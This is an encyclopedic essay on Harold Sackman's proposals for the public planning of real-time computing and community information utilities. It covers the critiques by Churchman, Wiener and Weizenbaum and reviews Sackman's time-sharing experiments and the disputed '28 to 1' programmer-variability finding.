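# Harold Sackman on the social planning of computing, and later debates on automation and AI

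## What Sackman proposed and why

Harold Sackman was an American researcher who studied how people work with computers and how societies should plan for them. From the late 1960s he argued that computing would change government, schooling and daily life faster than existing institutions could react. He wanted the public to decide in advance what large computer systems were for, to test them in measured trials, and to keep control of them after the engineers had finished.

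Sackman worked in Santa Monica, California, for the System Development Corporation (SDC) and then, in the 1970s, for RAND, a non-profit research institute. SDC wrote the programs for SAGE, the American air defence system of the 1950s, in which computers took in radar reports, tracked aircraft and helped officers direct fighters towards them. According to Baum's *The System Builders* (1981), SDC built the world's first large computer-based systems and employed seven hundred programmers in the mid-1950s, more than all its rivals combined. Sackman took from SAGE a model of what computers could do and a method for checking whether they did it. He published *Computers, system science, and evolving society: the challenge of man-machine digital systems* in 1967, and a year later set out the philosophical side of his position in a short conference paper.

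### Computing in the 1960s

In the early 1960s, most computer users punched a program and its data onto cards, handed the cards to an operator and came back hours later for a printout. This is called batch processing, because the machine runs jobs in turn. Under time-sharing, many people work directly with one computer at the same time, each at a terminal with a keyboard. The machine switches between them so quickly that each user seems to have it to himself. A typing error that delayed a batch user by half a day delayed a time-sharing user by a few seconds. It was less obvious whether people also solved problems better with time-sharing, and Sackman ran experiments to find out.

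Time-sharing also suggested a new kind of business, in which a company could use one machine to sell computing to many subscribers over telephone lines. Sackman called such a service an information utility if it was open to the general public and run or regulated like electricity or the telephone. By 1968 the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator of telephones and broadcasting, was holding an inquiry into the overlap between computing and communications. Sackman took the inquiry as a sign that the public's role was about to change. People who had never dealt directly with a computer had little reason to ask what it was for, but he thought they would need an answer once they had their own terminals and became participants.

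### The public philosophy of 1968

Sackman set out his proposal in "A public philosophy for real time information systems", a paper for the 1968 Fall Joint Computer Conference. The philosopher and systems theorist C. West Churchman, who saw the danger differently, contributed to the same session. Sackman began by complaining that his fellow computer scientists had taken refuge in the idea that human values lie outside science, so nobody had worked out what the new systems ought to do for society. He said the atomic scientists of the Second World War had learned that this idea was wrong. He added that declining to take a position amounted to choosing passivity and drift.

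Sackman was worried about real-time information systems, which he defined as systems that continually sense selected changes in their surroundings and respond soon enough to regulate some of those events while they are still going on. Their performance must also stay within acceptable limits, which the people in charge establish by constant testing. He did not mention computers in the definition. SAGE meets it because radar scans the sky and a fighter can reach a bomber before the bomber reaches its target. Batch jobs, historical studies, long-range plans and most simulations do not, because nobody uses them to act on events in progress. A system can also stop operating in real time when it fails. Sackman's examples include a missed bomber, a flood of typing errors in the airline reservation system SABRE, and a time-sharing computer with too many users.

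Sackman expected critics to call his definition too broad to mean anything, and he replied by pointing to the contrast with batch processing. This is only partly convincing, since a thermostat or a fire brigade would still fit the definition. The requirement of acceptable performance does more to make it specific, because somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable. Sackman wrote that real-time systems mould their surroundings "in accordance with a preconceived image", and most of the paper is about whose image that should be.

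Sackman next argued that real-time systems give information a new kind of power. Books and films store knowledge, and radio and television spread information faster, but they all leave action to the audience. A real-time system both collects information and acts on it, and Sackman concluded that information there "is expressed as power". He also predicted that wherever social knowledge became accessible to computers, real-time control would follow as surely as night follows day. He gave no argument for this prediction beyond the comparison, and there are counterexamples. A library catalogue can be kept on a computer for decades without leading to control over anyone. His weaker claim, that joining surveillance to response creates a new kind of power, does not depend on the prediction.

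From there he reached the paper's central claim. He argued that in a democracy the public is the ultimate source of social power, and that information power, as a form of social power, is therefore "ultimately a public trust". Whoever runs such a system holds it on the public's behalf. Sackman knew that this principle of legitimacy settled very little about administration, and he followed it with a long list of practical questions. Should people pay for public information by the meter, as they do for gas and water, or receive it free, as they receive radio? Should taxpayers support it, or private firms, or both? Where does public information end and private information begin? He also asked who would test these systems for their social effects, and "who evaluates the evaluators?" He did not answer that last question directly, but offered a general method taken from American philosophy.

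#### What he took from Peirce, James and Dewey

Sackman thought that pragmatism, the school of Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, already contained the philosophy that computing needed. Pragmatism judges ideas by their tested consequences in practice. Sackman took from Peirce the principle that the meaning of a statement lies in its conceivable practical consequences, and the view of science as inquiry that corrects itself over time. He took pluralism from James, who had contrasted his own loosely connected "pluriverse" with the "block universe" of philosophers who believed that reality followed one fixed design. Sackman used this contrast to support a multitude of systems and sciences, each suited to its situation.

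Dewey mattered most to Sackman. He wanted an informed public to apply experimental method to social affairs. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey hoped for a society in which people could trace the consequences of their collective actions and so become a public able to act. Sackman asked whether the information utility might be the instrument Dewey had lacked. Democracy would gain from the concentration of information power if the utility gathered public information and gave everyone fair access to it, and if people developed democratic procedures for using what they learned.

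Some of Sackman's borrowing was loose. He wrote that Peirce's knowledge of consequences had become feedback, that James's "cash-value" had become mission payload, and that Dewey's social inquiry had evolved into systems analysis and cost-benefit analysis. The last comparison loses much of Dewey's idea. Dewey meant inquiry that a public did for itself, partly to discover what it wanted, whereas a cost-benefit analysis is usually done by a few specialists, who start from a list of costs and benefits that somebody has already chosen.

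#### Values as hypotheses, citizens as experimenters

Sackman's boldest claim in the paper is that people can treat values as hypotheses. They can state a value, define it by operations that anyone can carry out, measure the results, and keep the finding open to further tests. He knew that the logical positivists, who held that only empirically testable or logical statements have meaning, would object to experiments in democracy or education as metaphysical, and he expected the same from most behaviourists. Suppose, to use an example not taken from Sackman, that a town wanted to test the belief that everybody should have free access to public records. It could give free access to some districts and charge a fee in others, then compare how many residents used the records and what they did with them. The trial would show a lot about the effects of free access but less about whether those effects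 were worth having. Sackman left that question to the public's continuing judgement of the results.

Sackman argued that the early pragmatists had never shown social experiments at work because they had no means of running them. Computers could now collect and analyse social data as events happened, and systems engineering, the practice of specifying, building and testing a whole system in stages, provided a way to organise the work. His evidence came from SAGE and from the Mercury, Gemini and Apollo space flights, where engineers had used the working system as its own laboratory, so that simulation, training and evaluation ran together. These projects succeeded, but everyone on Apollo agreed on the goal, whereas citizens often disagree about what social planning should achieve. An experiment designed by one side may measure things that the other side does not care about.

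Sackman proposed that every citizen be "both experimenter and subject", with a lifelong duty to help choose social experiments, judge their effects and apply what they taught. He thought this would require more participation than any democracy had achieved, including the city-states of ancient Greece. It would also require a different kind of education that gave people knowledge when a problem called for it. Society would start small, with prototype utilities that tested different ways of handling public information. Those in charge would publish the results, people would debate them, and the public or agencies answerable to it would approve the improved versions.

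#### Safeguards and a warning

Sackman conceded that social control had become "a terrifying notion when coupled with computers", and he mentioned Orwell's Big Brother and the Golem of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He argued that real-time control would serve the people only if rival experiments ran in the open and explored many alternatives, and if the public's choices were "real, not rigged". Designers also had to build in public participation while a system was still being designed and was cheap to change, and there had to be checks and balances between the public and each system's managers, operators and users. Without such arrangements, he expected a new technological elite to push the public aside.

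Sackman did not assume that more public control was always better. Electronic voting and polling would let people watch their representatives and express an opinion on each issue. He warned that this might subject officials to "a fickle and changeable public" and produce a more virulent form of the tyranny of the majority that Alexis de Tocqueville had described. The right balance between majorities, minorities and experts would have to come from long experiment. His closest answer to the question of who evaluates the evaluators was that competing groups would watch one another and the public would watch them all. This old and respectable answer depends on those groups having comparable access to the data and the skill to read it.

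### From philosophy to plan, 1970 to 1973

The paper described itself as suggestive and exploratory. Over the next few years, Sackman helped turn its central idea into something engineers could design and estimate the cost of. The University of Chicago, Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies sponsored a conference on the subject, and Sackman and Nie collected the papers in *The Information Utility and Social Choice* (1970). The chapters covered topics including regulation, public data banks, opinion polling, interest groups and the role of the elected representative. Sackman then reviewed the conference's lessons in *Planning Information Utilities for Community Excellence*, one of a group of RAND papers that contributed to Sackman and Boehm's 501-page volume, *Planning community information utilities* (1972). RAND used its paper series for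 its staff's individual scholarly work, often done in their own time, so the proposals were their authors' own and did not carry RAND's authority.

The plan centred on a prototype community information utility, a working service that one community would try before anyone built it on a larger scale. Parker, Boehm and Sackman (1972), in *Community Information Utilities*, summarised a conference on what the prototype should offer, how to provide it at reasonable cost, and what organisation and financing would suit it. The participants agreed on four points:

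- The service is a true public utility, but a community prototype should test it first.
- Everyone has a basic right to know and is entitled to public information.
- Everyone should have the option of a free terminal.
- The service should reach all levels of society and should not confine itself narrowly to geographical communities.

They could not agree on who should own the utility, whether terminals should follow a common standard, or who should manage the files of public information. They agreed on what people would receive, but most of their disputes were about who would be in charge. Four years earlier Sackman had called the control of information power the focal problem, and these disputes left it largely unresolved. A free terminal does little to solve it if the owner of the service can decide what the terminal shows.

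The technical side was much further along. In *Software for the Community Information Utility*, Cohen (1972) considered each proposed service's messages in and out, data files, links to other services, computing needs, share of the total workload, and security and privacy needs. He acknowledged that designers still did not know, for example, how to schedule work under heavy load, keep response times steady or measure performance, or how large the data bank would have to be. He recommended analysing each service closely, then simulating it and building pilot applications. Baran (1972) gave 44 pages to the network in *Computer-Communications for the Community Information Utility*. Separate papers covered system design and municipal services, the latter by Blum (1972).

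In *Education and Library Services for Community Information Utilities*, Farquhar (1972) described a home connected to television programmes, a computer and institutions such as the library, separately or all at once. He expected the home to become a centre of life for children and young adults again, and thought some "technical isolation" might follow. Researchers could have tested this forecast with a prototype by observing how families in the trial spent their time.

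Sackman's own papers from these years dealt with the people who would make and sell such systems. In *Computers and Social Choice* (1972) he argued that computing would bring about a new individualism, and that society, not the marketplace, should shape it. He urged the computer world to pursue professional certification, safeguards for users and public utility regulation, and he wanted schools at every level to teach introductory courses that would prepare people for mass information utilities. He included these measures among his conclusions as goals for the profession, but did not support them with a service-by-service treatment like Cohen's.

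Sackman made these proposals because he thought computing had brought the American public little humane or widely shared benefit. In *Computers and Human Problems* (1973), he estimated that the public had spent 100 billion dollars on computer technology within a generation. He accused vendors of a "gentleman's agreement" to hold down software costs by leaving out user training, testing and evaluation. An informal agreement of this kind is hard to document, and the claim remains Sackman's allegation. He also criticized university computer science for winning respectability through esoteric problems while ignoring people. His accusation against vendors explains why he cared so much about public trials. He included continual testing in his definition of a real-time information system, and he thought the industry had dropped it to save money.

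### Later work on professional responsibility

Sackman brought the theme of professional duty to the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a worldwide body of computing societies. He and Enid Mumford edited the proceedings of its first Human Choice and Computers conference, held in Vienna in 1974. Kreps and Fletcher write in *The impact of Human Choice and Computers and Technical Committee 9* that trade unionists, social scientists and technologists at the conference protested against being reduced to tools of management. In their closing chapter, Mumford and Sackman argued that human needs must come before technological and economic ones. Sackman chaired the IFIP committee on computers and society from 1984 to 1989. In its ranked list of objectives, he put the protection of individual rights first, employment and the quality of life second, and the social accountability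 of the profession fifth.

In 1988 Sackman started a project to write an IFIP code of ethics. Berleur, in *Key Issues in IFIP-SIG9.2.2 Approaches to Ethics of Computing*, records that the federation's General Assembly decided in 1992 that the time was not ripe and asked a task force for recommendations. The assembly adopted a code on 24 September 2020, and Kreps (2021), in *IFIP Code of Ethics*, presents it as the completion of Sackman's project. Sackman's influence on the code is documented but limited, since the task group adapted its text from the code that the Association for Computing Machinery, an American-based society, had published in 2018. The IFIP code is compulsory for people who serve on the General Assembly. For the wider profession it sets out ideals, and only two of its twenty-five principles deal with compliance.

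## Objections from Churchman, Wiener and Weizenbaum

In the conference proceedings from AFIPS (1968), the federation of American computing societies, Sackman's session opens with a paper by C. West Churchman of the University of California, Berkeley, and closes with Sackman's own. Both men thought computer scientists had avoided moral questions, but they disagreed about how a public information system would affect political power.

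### Who gains from a public information system

In *Real Time Systems and Public Information*, Churchman (1968) asked whether engineers could and should build systems that would inform the public about major policy issues more accurately and quickly. He asked the same two questions about systems that would report the public's opinions to legislators and officials. He thought none of these four questions had an obvious answer. Newspapers and broadcasters already did a reasonable job of informing people, yet few people made much use of them, so easier access might change little. This doubt also applies to the free home terminals that Sackman's colleagues proposed in 1972.

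Churchman then described two "world views" that lead to opposite answers. In the first, citizens have goals that sometimes conflict, and government tries to resolve the conflicts fairly. Citizens need to know which policies affect them, and their representatives need to know how a policy would affect citizens' goals. A good information system removes ignorance on both sides. People who hold this view should answer yes to all four questions, as long as a vast educational programme also teaches citizens to value information. Sackman's plan, which includes a right to know and lifelong education, comes close to this view.

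According to the rival view, there is no objective information about social policy. Information is a commodity with a price, and people use it to make others act as they want. Churchman gave an example from the Vietnam War. One man tells Americans that the North Vietnamese massacred 60,000 Catholics, and another tells them that American bombing killed as many North Vietnamese civilians. Each wants a reaction for or against the war, and each must choose his moment, because the same news has a different effect the second time. A more powerful information system gives some groups a better tool for manipulating the public, and which groups gain depends on who designs it. On this view, a single public system would provoke a reaction that ends in civil war or fascism, so there must at least be competing systems.

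Churchman argued that people can deceive with true statements by selecting or interpreting them. Someone who announces, during an alarm about the arms race, that the Soviet Union will produce more engineers than the United States is already arguing for a policy. Churchman's point answers a possible defense of the information utility, that a well-documented fact stays a fact whoever publishes it.

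Sackman could accept most of this, since he wanted rival experiments in the open and checks between the public and each system's managers. But a utility run like the electricity supply usually has one supplier in each town, which is hard to reconcile with competing systems. His best solution would be to separate the network from its content, so that one regulated company ran the lines and terminals while several organisations with different politics published on them. Evaluation would still be a problem, because when a city publishes the results of a trial, somebody has chosen what to measure and how to describe it. The results are therefore a commodity in Churchman's sense too, and Sackman would need rival groups to evaluate the same trial by their own criteria.

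The case for competition also has weaknesses. Churchman gave no argument for the prediction of civil war or fascism. Britain had only one domestic broadcaster until the 1950s and experienced neither, although its newspapers did compete. In a market for persuasion, the richer side can also buy more persuasion.

Churchman sympathised with the commodity view because he suspected its opponents of using objectivity to escape moral commitment. But he wanted to avoid relativism, so he held that morality makes some goals legitimate and others not, and that information is valid if it directs people towards the moral goals. Taken literally, this would make an accurate report invalid whenever it helped people pursue immoral goals.

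Churchman was much closer to Sackman on method. He wrote that nobody should claim expertise on morality. He thought people learn about it by living and even by experimenting, and that everyone is both subject and observer. Sackman described the citizen in almost the same way, as "both experimenter and subject". The practical difference is that Churchman wanted designers to state their moral commitments before they built anything, and he complained that no study of morality ever got into the proposals. Sackman's prototypes could have met this demand if each one had started with a published statement of whose goals it served.

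### Machines that outrun correction

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He died in 1964, three years before Sackman published his book on computers and society, so he never commented on the plan. His arguments are relevant to it because they concern what people need to correct a machine.

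Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used checkers to attack the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. A simple checkers program gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to its wins, and continues with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer.

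Wiener concluded that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but too late, so that their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". An off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position.

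Sackman hoped that fast systems would let society respond to events in time, whereas Wiener thought their speed could remove the chance to respond. Sackman's definition of a real-time information system allows for both outcomes. It requires the system to act soon enough to change events, but does not require that anyone can follow what the system is doing. In SAGE, officers stood between the computer and the fighters, but the system could have met the definition without them. Sackman also required constant testing, but testing helps only if people get the results before the harm is done.

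Wiener's other worry was that a machine would carry out the purpose people had stated instead of the one they intended. He illustrated it with "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. The money arrives as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener thought a learning machine trained on war games might likewise sacrifice the nation to win on points. He wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started must be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

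In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained why this danger is greater with automatic machinery than in ordinary life. People usually pursue a goal in stages, compare their progress with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. They can't do this if they cannot inspect the machine until it has finished. He also considered "failsafe" devices, which are designed to fail harmlessly, such as a pump that empties itself instead of exploding. He thought them useful against dangers already recognised but of very little value against others.

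#### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He said that a machine has no will, and that the intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules.

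Samuel was right that a checkers program does not want anything, but Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine having a will. The talisman in the story is dangerous because it grants exactly what the father asks for. The same problem can arise with what Samuel calls subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can tell a program to win without foreseeing everything the rules allow it to do to win.

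Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. He pointed to the large positive contribution of computers and observed that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realised. The second observation weakens his verdict, because Wiener's warning about fully automatic production had not yet been fully tested.

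#### The bottle factory

One of Wiener's examples shows that Sackman's method of testing and correcting can work only when people discover mistakes in time to fix them. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

A faster machine must be checked more often to limit the loss from a fault. If the factory in the story made 10,000 unsalable bottles a day, to use an invented figure, the owner would have about 1.8 million after six months. If he had counted his unsold stock every week, he would have found the fault with at most 70,000 bottles in the warehouse. With a machine ten times as fast, up to 700,000 would accumulate between weekly counts, and he would have to count about every seventeen hours to keep the loss down to 70,000.

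Frequent checks do not help if the owner checks the wrong thing. If he counts only the bottles he makes, every report will look excellent until the business runs short of money. He has to count unsold bottles, so he must already suspect that he could make too many. The fault must also be one he can undo. He can melt down surplus glass, but he cannot easily reopen a competitor that his cheap bottles drove out of business, and nobody can recall the missiles after a machine has started a nuclear war.

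Sackman's prototypes were suited to catching faults such as slow terminals, wrong bills and confusing instructions, which show up within weeks and are easy to correct. Many social effects take much longer to appear. According to Multicians' *Some Thoughts About the Social Implications of Accessible Computing*, people felt the full influence of products such as cars and power tools only years after the technology appeared.

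Long trials are also a problem because the meaning of their measurements changes over time. Wiener gave the example of steel production, where the figures mean something different after each new way of making steel and each new competing material. He thought it a sham to apply precise formulas to such loosely defined quantities. Sackman's best reply would be to compare similar towns over the same short period, so that outside changes affected all of them. This works for quick effects but not for those that take a generation.

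Wiener did offer something that Sackman could use. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he recommended that machine translation begin as a joint system, in which the machine proposes several versions of a sentence and an expert chooses among them. He wanted the same arrangement for medical diagnosis. If people make decisions throughout the process, they can learn that something has gone wrong before the end of a trial. But this slows the system down, and speed was much of the attraction of real-time systems.

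#### Automation and work

Wiener's warnings about jobs point to a different limit of local trials. In a 1949 essay, unpublished at the time and later described by the journalist John Markoff in the *New York Times*, he wrote that if factories combined the new machines with the existing way of valuing workers, the result would be "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a 1950 book for general readers, he predicted that demand for purely repetitive factory labour would end abruptly and permanently. He thought farm workers were better protected because crops, weather and ground vary so much.

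American manufacturers were already adopting computers by the time Sackman wrote. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that they used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Optimists expected higher productivity and relief from drudgery, while critics expected unemployment and jobs that turned the remaining workers into parts of the machinery.

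In "Machines Smarter Than Men?", a February 1964 interview in *U.S. News & World Report*, Wiener said that computers would take many more jobs and that society could no longer value a man by the work he did. He also said that automation was no longer compatible with laissez-faire, since an automatic factory could easily make more than its market could buy. A trial in one town would miss much of this, because if a computerised factory there does well, the job losses may fall on a rival's workers in another state, outside the experiment.

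Sackman would presumably answer that workers should have a say from the start, through their unions or as citizens. Wiener was less hopeful about the unions. In a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he described their officials as occupied with wages and working conditions and "totally unprepared" for the larger political and technical questions. He blamed this on their lack of opportunity for broader training, which Sackman's programme of public education was meant to provide.

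### Tasks that computers should not do

Joseph Weizenbaum objected to the question that a trial is meant to answer. According to *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), he designed the first computerised banking system before joining MIT in the 1960s. There he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist, and people's reaction to it led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

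In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) complained that people had let technology determine which questions they asked. He wrote that the ordinary person's question about a new system, "is it good?", becomes "will it work?" in technology. Large data banks make sensible people wonder whether society needs them at all, but the discussion soon turns to how engineers can make them safe. This criticism applied less to Sackman than to most of his colleagues, because he had asked in 1968 what public systems were for. But once his prototype existed, its evaluation would mostly have compared different versions of an information utility. To address Weizenbaum's question, a trial would also have to allow for a decision to have no information utility.

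Weizenbaum also argued that large systems become impossible to correct. Teams of programmers build them over many years, and most of the programmers have left by the time the systems come into use. Nobody understands the whole system, so any substantial change is likely to make it stop working. His example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which everyone disliked but too many people depended on to give up. He quoted Wiener's passage on criticism that comes too late and thought this was already happening. He feared the results most in military and political planning, where officials could treat a system's output as a decision for which no person was responsible.

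This is a serious difficulty for Sackman, because a trial is of little use if nobody can repair the faults it reveals. His rule that the public should take part while a system was still cheap to change partly answers it. He could also require every prototype to come with a working way to return to the old service. But returning may be expensive for a town that has closed its records office and dismissed the clerks.

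#### Machine psychotherapy

*Computer Power and Human Reason* went further, and Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described its subject as the immorality of giving computers tasks "that ought to be done only by humans". RAND, where Sackman worked in the 1970s, issued a review titled *A Computer and Its Man*. According to its summary, Weizenbaum also thought that certain kinds of research ought not to be done. By contrast, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had written of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines" although they seemed to require human intelligence.

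John McCarthy, the computer scientist who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review. Weizenbaum (1976) answered him point by point in *A Response to John McCarthy*. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy traced the book to "new left" politics and could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon. He thought that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that the resulting image of what it means to be human would do too much harm to the whole culture.

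Sackman held that people can test values, so he could answer part of Weizenbaum's objection by proposing an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign patients to a human therapist or a machine, and ask them before and after treatment how they felt and how they saw themselves. If the machine's patients did not come to think of themselves as objects, one of Weizenbaum's predictions would be wrong. An effect on the culture would be much harder to detect, since it could spread to people who had never used the machine and might take decades to appear.

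Part of the objection also does not depend on results. Weizenbaum held, as a matter of fact, that treating a person as less than a whole person dehumanises him, and no cure rate could refute that claim. Most people reason this way about some things. A town can decide without a trial that residents may not sell their votes, even if buyers and sellers would both be satisfied. Sackman's method can inform such decisions, but people have to set some limits before they experiment, if only to decide which experiments are permissible.

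The harder problem for Weizenbaum is who should set those limits. He wrote in the book that people who know who they are do not need to ask what they should do. McCarthy found this remark "menacing" because he thought that applying it to particular cases would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum answered that he had meant the opposite, since people do not need experts to guide them on moral questions. His answer shows that he did not want a priesthood, but it does not settle what happens when two people who know who they are disagree about machine therapy. Sackman at least proposed a public procedure for settling such disagreements.

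#### Computers and institutions

Weizenbaum's second claim in the book would be hard to test in a trial. He wrote, in a passage that Stalder (1999) quoted, that the problems of growth and complexity after the Second World War could have forced political innovation. But the computer, he argued, arrived "just in time" to relieve the pressure and "was used to conserve America's social and political institutions". He thought much the same had happened in Japan and Germany.

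A welfare office that cannot keep up with its paperwork may buy a computer and clear the backlog. A trial comparing it with an office that has no computer will then show a success. Without the computer, the government might have had to simplify the rules or raise payments so that fewer people needed separate claims. The trial does not measure the value of those reforms. Sackman could fix the design by adding a third office that keeps its typewriters and adopts simpler rules. His call for rival experiments allows for this, although the officials who pay for a computer trial may not want to include a third office.

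Weizenbaum's historical claim is hard to confirm, because nobody can observe postwar America without computers. His emphasis also changed. In 1972 he wrote that computers had affected society much less than the mass media suggested and that their real impact was still to come, but four years later he credited them with preserving the political structure of three countries. It is also not obvious that doing without computers would have been better, since he said the old structures might have tottered instead of being renovated.

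### Halting development or channelling it

Weizenbaum rejected the idea that technical progress is inevitable. In his 1972 article, he called it thoroughly immoral to argue that "if I don't do it, someone else will", and he wanted individual computer scientists to decide what work they would refuse. Robert Fano, who directed MIT's large time-sharing project, had told U.S. News & World Report in 1964 that stopping computer technology was like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and that people should build dams and waterworks to control the flow. Wiener, interviewed in the same issue, agreed that nobody could undo the knowledge, but he said people had restrained technical advances before, and that a country with a new weapon does not have to use it immediately.

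Sackman's approach would favour letting development continue through public trials, with independent evaluators and the power to withdraw a system that failed. The best argument for a halt is Wiener's, that a trial cannot correct a disaster if nobody survives to measure it. A mistaken halt is easier to reverse than a catastrophe because a government can lift a ban, but patients cannot get back the years they lost without a treatment that computers would have helped to find. A halt would also prevent some of the tests that could show whether it was necessary. The choice therefore depends on whether evaluators can find dangerous faults before anyone is exposed to them, and whether they have the authority to stop development when they do.

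## What Sackman's experiments and reviews found

Before Sackman proposed measured trials for whole communities, he took part in small controlled experiments with programmers. These gave him his firmest results, but they covered narrow questions, such as how long people take to debug a program. He later reviewed several working computer systems and their users, without a comparison group. Forecasters were meanwhile polling experts about the long-term social effects that interested him most, and he concluded that most of the poll results were probably unreliable.

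### Time-sharing against batch processing

In 1968 Sackman reviewed the five available experiments comparing time-sharing with batch processing. They had 212 participants in all, most of them students. He had helped run the only one with experienced professionals. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, describes that experiment in detail.

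Twelve SDC programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs. One program solved algebraic equations that a user typed in, and the other found the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Six programmers debugged the algebra program with time-sharing and the maze program with batch processing, and the other six did the reverse. Statisticians call this design a Latin square because, in a grid with a row for each group and a column for each way of working, each problem appears once in every row and column. Every programmer worked both ways, and each problem was debugged both ways, so an unusually slow programmer or a harder problem raises both averages.

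The researchers simulated batch processing on the time-shared computer. Programmers gave staff written instructions for each run and got the results two hours later. Debugging took an average of 19.3 hours with time-sharing and 31.2 with batch processing. With so few people and such varied results, the difference in raw hours was not statistically significant. It became significant only after the researchers took square roots to shrink the extreme values and adjusted for each person's coding skill.

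The hours also included turnaround time, so six two-hour waits would account for the whole difference. The computer scientist Lampson (1967) criticised the study mainly for failing to consider what its numbers meant. The experiment is good evidence that waiting for results slows people down, but weak evidence that they solve problems better at a terminal.

Gold came closer to addressing that second question. He gave 60 students a computer model of the construction industry and asked them to find rules that would maximise a small builder's profit. Students with time-sharing spent 15.5 hours on the problem, against 19.3 for the batch group, and earned a simulated profit of $1,404 against $1,215. Independent raters also judged that the time-sharing students understood the problem better. But these students used over five times as much computer time, partly because they did extra editing on the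 machine, and the total cost was about the same for both groups.

Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig found the opposite for programmer time. Their four students spent about twice as long on their programs with time-sharing as with batch processing, and the cost was $1,579 instead of $1,075, although they finished in fewer days. These students had learned to program with batch processing and kept those habits at the terminal. Erikson's experiment gave time-sharing an advantage, because the nine trainees used a language designed for it in both conditions. Smith compared ordinary batch processing with a version that returned results within minutes, and 70 percent of his 127 students preferred the faster service.

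The table shows which way of working used less in each experiment, and gives the ratio where Sackman reported one. For Smith's experiment, "time-sharing" means the fast batch service.

| Experiment | Participants | Human time | Computer time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erikson | 9 trainees | Time-sharing, 1.9 to 1 | Time-sharing, 3.4 to 1 | Time-sharing |
| Gold | 60 students | Time-sharing, 1.2 to 1 | Batch, 5.7 to 1 | About equal |
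| Grant and Sackman | 12 professionals | Time-sharing, 1.6 to 1 | Batch, 1.4 to 1 | About equal |
| Schatzoff and colleagues | 4 students | Batch, 2.1 to 1 | Time-sharing, 1.1 to 1 | Batch, 1.5 to 1 |
| Smith | 127 students | Time-sharing, 1.2 to 1 | Batch, 1.5 to 1 | About equal |

Sackman took the median ratio for human time, 1.2 to 1 in favour of time-sharing, and reported a saving of roughly 25 percent. The ratio implies a saving of about 17 percent (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17). He may have reversed the comparison. In Gold's experiment, the batch group took about 25 percent longer than the time-sharing group, so time-sharing saved 20 percent. Sackman called his figure a crude rule of thumb and did not claim it was stable, which was sensible given how much the five experiments differed.

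A later experiment at the Air Force Academy removed some of these differences by using the same computer and programming language for both methods. Sackman (1973) reported in *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* that 415 cadets took the same elapsed time to solve their problems either way. Batch processing was easier for beginners with well-defined problems, and time-sharing suited skilled users with open-ended ones. The cadets still preferred time-sharing. In *Computer Systems Analysis Methodology*, Boehm (1970) similarly found in experiments that limiting users' time at the terminal annoyed them but improved their results.

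These findings matter for the public trials Sackman wanted. A town may reasonably care whether residents enjoy a service, but their enjoyment does not show that the service helps them. The experiments also left out most of social life, since every participant worked alone on a set problem, and nobody lost a job or had private records exposed.

### The "28 to 1" claim

Later writers most often quoted the finding about differences between programmers. One of the twelve took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and another took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Sackman and colleagues also found ratios of 16 to 1 for the time spent coding that program and 6 to 1 for its length. They concluded that the differences between programmers were considerably larger than the difference between time-sharing and batch processing, and suggested that employers could save a great deal by weeding out poor programmers.

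In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey traced how the ratio had spread. The original report listed every programmer's results, but the most cited version gave only the extremes. A panellist mentioned the range at a NATO conference on software engineering in October 1968. The trade press picked it up from there, and textbooks repeated it as evidence that productivity varied at least tenfold even among experienced programmers.

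Dickey reexamined the original data and found that the two programmers had worked under very different conditions. The slower one wrote in machine language and waited two hours for each run. The faster one used time-sharing and a high-level language, which lets a programmer write in a notation closer to ordinary algebra. The ratio therefore combined the effects of the person, the language and the system. After allowing for the language and system, Dickey put the difference between people at about 5 to 1.

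Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, corrected the same data less drastically than Dickey. He got 14 to 1 by keeping the time-sharing and batch groups apart, and 9.5 to 1 by also leaving out the three machine-language programmers. Dickey had excluded one more person, who learned the high-level language for the experiment. With only twelve participants, excluding one person can change the ratio a lot.

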